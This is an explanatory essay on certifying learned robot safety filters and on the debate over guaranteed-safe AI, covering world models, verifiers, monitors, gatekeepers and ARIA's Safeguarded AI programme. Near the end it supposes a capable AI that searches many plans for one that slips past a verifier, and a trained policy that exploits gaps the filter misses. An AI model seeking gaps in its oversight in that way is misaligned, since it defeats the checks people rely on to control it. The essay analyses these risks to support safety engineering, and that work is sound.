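Suppose a manufacturer wants the learned filter to be the only thing that protects people from the arm. Several requirements in the European Union's Machinery Regulation would make this difficult:

- Errors in the logic of the control system must not lead to hazardous situations. The section on control systems gives no permitted failure rate.
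- The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function during its own risk assessment. The machine may not change its settings or rules where the change could create a hazard.
- If part of a protective device fails, the machine must stop or be unable to start.
- A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.

A VLM that writes new constraints for every scene arguably changes the machine's rules each time. If it lists a knife in one scene and overlooks it in the next, the change is dangerous. The requirement to stop after a failure is just as hard to meet. Software can detect that a camera has gone dark and halt the arm, but a model that overlooks a knife gives an answer that looks normal. Filters that estimate their own uncertainty would catch only some of these cases.

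The Regulation allows a manufacturer to fall short of an objective that the state of the art makes unattainable, but the manufacturer must still come as close to it as possible. A notified body therefore has some room for judgement, but the test results for current models give the manufacturer little support. The VLM with the best overall score in the test by Tabbara and colleagues missed 44% of visible failures. The proof about the filter would not help, because it concerns a part of the system that the assessor would probably have accepted anyway.

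A different design has a much better chance. The manufacturer fixes conventional limits in advance, such as a low speed, a bounded workspace and a certified sensor that stops the arm when a person comes close. The learned model may then add restrictions but never remove any:

permitted set = fixed set ∩ learned set ⊆ fixed set

Whatever the model outputs, the robot stays within limits that the assessor has already accepted. If the model overlooks a laptop, the robot is no less safe than a conventional one. The assessor still must check whether the model's added restrictions can cause harm, for example by stopping the arm in the path of a cart, but engineers can test this without knowing the model's miss rate.

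Because the fixed limits must be strict enough to protect people on their own, the manufacturer gives up most of the extra speed and freedom that a good model of hazards was supposed to allow. In this arrangement the learned filter makes the robot safer but adds almost nothing to the case for certification.

A manufacturer would need evidence about the learned part under the conditions of use to claim credit for it. This is feasible for a narrow task. In a packing cell with 40 known products, engineers can list the hazards, photograph each product in every kind of lighting and measure how often the model misses a product. They cannot do the same for every kitchen a robot might work in. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to log the versions of safety software they upload after sale and keep the log for five years, so an authority could check whether the tests covered the installed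 version.

For self-evolving systems, the machine must also be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. In a filter like AEGIS, the data would include the obstacle's name, its place in the image, the ellipsoid and each correction. The record should also include the camera images, because an object the model overlooked will appear nowhere else.

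### What a stated assumption makes possible

Supporters base their best reply to the complaint about labels on such records. An auditor can check a filter's stated assumption, whereas an unfiltered VLA model turns images into motions with no explicit statement of where the hazards are. Under the definition Li and colleagues use, an assumption must be falsifiable. They cite a proof by Yang and Ozay that holds only if missing measurements stay within a fixed limit, such as two in any ten consecutive measurements. A few lines of code can count the missing measurements and stop the machine when they exceed the limit.

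After an accident, an engineer can also use the records to find out whether the model named the wrong object, the software cut off the tip of the right one, or the elbow hit something the filter was never meant to cover. Each fault needs a different repair. With an unfiltered policy, the engineer knows only that the network produced a bad motion.

Engineers can also audit an unfiltered policy by running it thousands of times and counting the collisions, and a filtered robot needs the same test. The filter adds the chance to find a broken assumption before it causes harm, but only if the assumption is precise enough to test. The theorem by Hu and colleagues assumes "accurate safety assessment" without a figure for how accurate, and an audit would require one. An assumption that could be audited provides no more assurance than any other untested one until someone audits it.

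Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state the perception quality their guarantees need, including the longest permissible delay and the minimum detection rate for objects that matter to safety. They should also report how the results change when perception gets worse. For guarantees that involve chance, Li and colleagues propose a standard form:

Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

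The inner probability, over Ω, is taken over the robot's runs, and the outer one, over D, is taken over the random draw of test data. With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula means the guarantee holds in at least 99% of runs, and the test procedure would wrongly support this conclusion at most 5% of the time. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent runs without a failure are just enough to support this claim.

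An honest claim would keep this measured part apart from the proved part and name what neither covers. For a filter like AEGIS in a fenced packing cell, with invented test results, it could read as follows:

> We have proved that the filter keeps the robot's hand from touching an obstacle if the ellipsoid around the obstacle encloses it, the obstacle stays still, and the hand moves as modelled. A trained vision model supplies the ellipsoid, and we have only tested that part. In 300 independent scenes at this site, each arranged so that the unfiltered robot would have hit the obstacle, the ellipsoid enclosed it every time. For scenes of this kind, we are 95% confident that the model fails less than 1% of the time. The filter does not protect against contact with the rest of the arm or a carried object, or against any danger other than collision. We have not tested it with glass objects or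 in poor light. These results apply only to the installed version of the model. The fence and the speed limit are still needed.

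## The dispute over world models in guaranteed-safe AI

An accurate safety claim for a robot filter separates what engineers have proved from what they have only tested. The same distinction underlies a larger dispute over whether proofs can keep highly capable AI systems from doing harm.

### A guarantee relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) as a family of approaches with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, a broader concept than the learned predictor that roboticists call a world model. The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does, in a form outsiders can check.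 The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, allow for more outcomes than can really happen.

A robot filter has a counterpart for each part:

| Part of GS AI | Counterpart in a filter | In the cup example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Equations of motion and estimated positions of objects | How the arm moves and where the laptop is |
| Safety specification | The rule behind the safe set | No water above electronics |
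| Verifier | The barrier condition and the invariance theorem | The hand never enters the block above the laptop |

The supplied safe set combines the first two rows because the laptop's position is part of the world model and the rule against carrying water above it is part of the specification. The perception assumption therefore covers two separate claims, that the world model is accurate and that the specification is complete.

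Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The invariance theorem for a filter like the one Brunke and colleagues built belongs at level 9 of 10 for verifiers, because it gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. The filter's specification reaches at most level 4 of 7, because the rule is a formula but a neural network labels which points in space count as "laptop". The simulator inside a latent safety filter would be at level 1 of 5 for world models, because it is a trained black box.

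A footnote shows how an unreliable world model weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and somebody has proved that a policy is safe for n steps relative to the model. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the formula gives 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000 steps, which is 50 seconds for a filter that corrects commands 20 times a second. It assumes the worst case, in which any error in the model leads to harm. The proof doesn't supply ε, which has to come from evidence about the world, as does the miss rate m of a learned safe set.

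Dalrymple and colleagues give household robots as one example. The specification includes preventing harm to humans, the world model covers the variety of homes and the limits on the robot, and the AI system consists of vision-language models that keep learning. Dalrymple and colleagues don't explain how to define harm formally in a home or how a verifier would check for it. A learned safe set is one attempt to fill that gap.

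### Proof as the only path to control

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the stronger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control over advanced AI. They argue that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. Proofs may be hard to find, but simple, reliable hardware can check them with little computation. People therefore don't need to understand or trust the AI, because the hardware blocks any action the AI proposes without a valid proof that the action follows the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro would put such hardware into drones, robots, DNA synthesis machines and the chips that run AI. One of their examples is a plane that cannot be flown into buildings, a safeguard similar to the ground-avoidance filter on the F-16.

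In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that ordinary guardrails, which try to prevent harm, are not enough against a superintelligent adversary, and that the harm has to be physically impossible.

An AI can't prove a false theorem, but its proof can rely on an inaccurate model of the world. If a plane's map omits a new tower, the plane can hit the tower despite a valid proof that the route is clear on that map. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to control the specification, with help from AI. They also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. A VLM that writes a new safe set for every scene would not meet that standard, although Dalrymple and colleagues allow learned components inside a specification.

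### Symbols, models and measurements

Critics object that a proof about symbols does not guarantee safety in the physical world. They point to the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal errors would not make it fail, but this did not guarantee a safe landing or rule out a short circuit in the computer. Critics also cite an estimate that computer and software faults make up only about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission.

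Extending the proof to the landing would require a model of the physical world, and critics argue that good models are scarce where the danger is greatest. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, they say, scientists would have to simulate years of a virus's activity inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

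Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the system's present state. Critics note that mapping about a millionth of a human brain took years and 1.4 petabytes of data. For a robot arm, engineers have good equations of motion and sensors that measure the joints precisely, but the robot lacks reliable data on which objects are around it. For robots, this objection is therefore about the perception assumption.

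In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from experience with software. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users, and favours formal verification as one method among several. Hatfield-Dodds mainly objects that a world model and a verifier have only "moved [the original problem] around a bit", because somebody must still show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather list the possible harms and ask why each would or would not happen.

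Another objection in the talk is that neural networks have far too many weights to reason about formally. This applies to the model that supplies the safe set, since proving that a VLM never overlooks a laptop would require reasoning about its weights, which nobody can do. It does not apply to the AI under control, in either GS AI or robot filters, because a filter checks the policy's commands and proves nothing about its weights.

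The sharpest exchange concerns DNA. Hatfield-Dodds said that formally checking whether DNA is safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the proposal was much simpler, with a biosafety board listing safe sequences and a gatekeeper on the machine refusing to make any others. Such a gatekeeper seems feasible, because comparing a sequence with a list requires no model of the body. But the 2023 paper also proposed that AI systems for biochemical design should make only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that would verify whether a sequence's risk stays below a bound. Hatfield-Dodds therefore read the original proposal fairly, and Omohundro defended a narrower one.

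### Bounds instead of exact predictions

Supporters of GS AI reply that critics demand more precision than a proof needs. If the danger starts at 60 degrees, a model that correctly predicts the temperature will stay below 50 is enough, even if it doesn't predict the actual temperature. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation because it includes everything that can happen, along with some things that can't.

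Robot filters already use this idea. A safety margin allows for every position an obstacle might have within the error bound, and OcclusionCBF allows for every position a hidden vehicle could reach. Supporters propose a similar approach for viruses. Scientists would check whether any of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell by interacting with proteins on the cell's surface. This is far more practical than simulating a body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only one route to harm, and would miss another that critics had mentioned, in which someone inserts DNA directly into a cell with a gene-editing tool.

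Some critics doubt that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and useful. Engineers have built them for collisions. KNOWS treats every detected object except the target as an obstacle, which doesn't require identifying those objects. Safety rules that depend on what the objects are are much harder to handle this way. A model that accounted for every possible hazard in a kitchen would forbid carrying anything above, beside or towards anything else, so the robot couldn't work.

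People are hard to model too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a person as a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them. A mobile robot could assume that a person may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. If the robot needs half a second to stop, it must allow for the person moving a metre. But one critic asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology for an AI that might manipulate people. If the set of behaviours includes being persuaded to do something terrible, the verifier would reject almost every message to a person. Supporters concede that natural language is too open for GS AI to make chatbots safe.

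### Monitors, backups and short horizons

Supporters also point out that the proof can be combined with a monitor that compares what happens with what the world model predicted, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when they differ. One critic liked the monitor but said it would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

When a guarantee is conditional, a monitor can check the condition while the system runs. The critic's remark is fairer as a comment on the word "guaranteed", and one supporter agreed that the name suggests more than several imperfect layers of protection. A monitor helps only if the model's mistake becomes visible in time. If a robot's map puts a cart in the wrong place, the cameras may reveal the difference before a collision. If the specification doesn't mention water above laptops, the cup moves exactly as predicted until it spills, so the monitor detects no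 error.

Another suggestion is for the verifier to check only that, after the next couple of steps, the backup controller could still bring the system to safety. Predictive robot filters work in much the same way. The shorter horizon makes the proof far easier, but it doesn't reduce exposure to errors in the model. With ε = 0.001, a proof over two steps holds with probability of at least 99.8%. Over 1,000 steps the system relies on 500 such proofs, and the probability that all of them hold can again be as low as 37%. A short horizon reduces this risk only if new measurements correct the model between proofs. Measurements can correct an obstacle's position, but they don't add a rule that is missing from the model.

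### Assumptions in the open

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models by arguing that any strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. They argue that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit, so outsiders can challenge them, as regulators do in other industries.

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI and of robot filters both argue that explicit assumptions can be audited, but stating an assumption does not test it. Engineers can also assess a robot without any model of its surroundings, by running it thousands of times and counting how often it causes harm. They cannot do that for an AI whose failure might start a pandemic, so the case for explicit assumptions is stronger for very dangerous systems than for robot arms.

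Critics also complain that advocates cite narrow, well-understood systems to argue that proofs are feasible, but the most powerful AI to argue that proofs are necessary. The 2023 and 2024 papers give some grounds for this. Tegmark and Omohundro offer a way to control superintelligent AI, but the tasks they call easiest to specify include blocking logins without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues list code translation alongside stabilising the climate. Later defences of GS AI are more modest. They recommend it for uses such as power grids and supply chains, and describe it as a way to contain and use capable systems rather than as the only path to controllable AI.

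A correct proof is of little use to people who can't tell whether it applies to the machine they are using. Critics point out that a buyer cannot see whether every circuit in a DNA synthesiser matches its proof, and that users of an online AI have no access to the machine. Supporters suggest cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. Robot filters avoid part of this problem, because the manufacturer can install and inspect the filter in a machine that the buyer then owns. But a software update can change the perception model, and the earlier test results then no longer apply.

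### The British programme changes course

The main public attempt to build GS AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it, and Nora Ammann now directs it. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the original plan, in early 2024, was to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

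ARIA has since dropped two parts of that plan. According to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme in November 2025 because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to have many of the necessary abilities soon. The £18 million for that work went to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* then announced that a planned second funding round for applications combining software with physical processes would not go ahead. The focus moved to cybersecurity, and rolling funding for it was open when ARIA's *Funded projects* was last updated. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

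ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, and Dalrymple adds that results come faster in information technology, so the changes don't show that the critics were right about physical models. But ARIA has moved towards the kind of problem its critics always thought suited to proof. A firewall, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration, handles messages and instructions that people designed and documented. These are far easier to model than a kitchen, although the errors in the processor description behind CompCert show that even documented machines can differ from their models. "Robotics in human environments" appears only in a list of possible applications. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and may yet produce evidence about physical systems, but it offers no tested answer for robots now.

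### Learned models and the human world

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that even an accurate model of physics is too narrow to check an AI's actions, because their consequences depend on how people think and behave. The model used to check them must therefore include the social and mental worlds. Robots give this argument some support. In HazardArena, the judge allowed a robot arm to throw valuables away. The action was physically safe, but it was harmful because someone owned the objects and wanted them, which a depth camera cannot measure.

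Worden also argues that the checking model must not be a neural network. His example is a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, he argues, we know only that those 120 answers are right. This goes too far, because by the 3/n rule, 300 random questions without an error would put the error rate on similar questions below about 1% with 95% confidence, whatever is in the table. But Worden is right that the result doesn't carry over to questions of a different kind, or to questions an opponent picks because the table gets them wrong.

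In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026), a researcher at the University of York, finds that learned world models in the robotics sense predict well but usually leave out the assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints that an assurance argument needs. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without showing how the risk changes when visibility gets worse during a drive. The colour-camera model that Kim and colleagues trained on the pan of wax fits this description.

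Some researchers are more hopeful about learned world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a simpler version that can be formally analysed, and cites work that measures the error between the two, which would quantify part of the uncertainty. But *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that somebody must still check a learned world model against reality, so learning the model changes where testing is needed but doesn't remove the need for it.

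An agent may not discover the error from its own experience either. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues that when every world model an agent can consider is wrong, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic, and the agent may keep the false belief permanently. Filters can have a similar problem when the software checks itself, as ACoFi does.

### When proofs become cheap

Finding proofs used to take the most effort, but AI has quickly changed that. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI's success rate at proving that existing code meets its specification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write the code as well, it succeeded in 27% of cases in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) cites much larger results, including a formal economics library of 986,000 lines. It also cites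 a new bound on a long-standing problem about the zeta function, which an AI system found on its own and which was then formalised in Lean. Based on a formal-methods specialist's personal experience, the paper concludes that machine-checked proof has turned from a burden into something that makes fast AI-written software usable.

Critics had expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help with models and specifications in time, and faster proofs don't resolve that doubt. Ammann writes that as proof gets easier, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is funding tools to help people examine them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on checking AI agents' plans, finds that when models translate ordinary language into formal rules, the rules are usually well formed but often mean something different from the original. A verifier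 can then prove that a plan follows a rule nobody intended.

For robot filters, this shift happened before AI could write proofs, because proving the invariance theorem was never the hard part. In the risk bound u(m + e) + w, making proofs easier to write lowers only e, the chance that the enforcement code is faulty. A faster theorem prover would not have corrected the unnecessary rules that GPT-4o wrote for Brunke and colleagues' robot arm.

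AI could still make modelling easier. Supporters expect it to draft models, search for contradictions and show people surprising cases that a specification would allow. A robot maker could already ask several AI models for objects that a kitchen rule fails to cover, and have people decide which suggestions are sensible. This helps less if the AI models miss the same objects, and tests have found strongly correlated errors among language models.

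### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

In both debates a proof holds only relative to a description of the world, and a stronger proof does not make the description more accurate. But engineers can check a robot's safe set against photographs, near misses and broken cups many times a day, then replace the model and start a new count of its misses. In a packing cell with known products they can learn the miss rate within weeks, and a mistake usually means one broken bottle.

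Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridge building to argue for theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. Engineers could learn from those collapses, but if the harm is a pandemic, there may be no chance to learn from the first failure, and no series of 300 trials can establish a failure rate beforehand.

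The policies also behave differently. A VLA model usually has no goal of getting past its filter. It may steer into a gap in the safe set because bad light affects both, but it doesn't look for the gap. A highly capable AI might. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is harmful and also passes the verifier because of an error in the world model. An AI that proposes a plan at random causes harm once in a thousand times. If it wants the harmful outcome and can examine 5,000 independent plans, the chance that at least one fits is

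1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A miss rate measured on ordinary plans is almost no guide to this case. The problem can also arise with robots. If engineers train a policy with the filter switched on and reward only finished tasks, training will favour any shortcut that the filter fails to block, including one through a glass vase that the cameras don't detect. Training should therefore penalise collisions that the filter misses, which requires another way to detect them.

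A robot would trigger a rare fault in its enforcement code only by chance, but a hostile AI would search for one. Tegmark and Omohundro are therefore right that proving the enforcement correct matters more against such an opponent, and their critics are right that errors in the world model matter more too.

Omohundro's list of approved DNA sequences is a reasonable response to both problems. Like the fixed limits around a learned robot filter, it permits only what people have already accepted, so an AI searching for gaps has far fewer places to look. But it would block every useful sequence that nobody has approved yet, and the board would have to consider whether someone could join several harmless sequences into a dangerous one.
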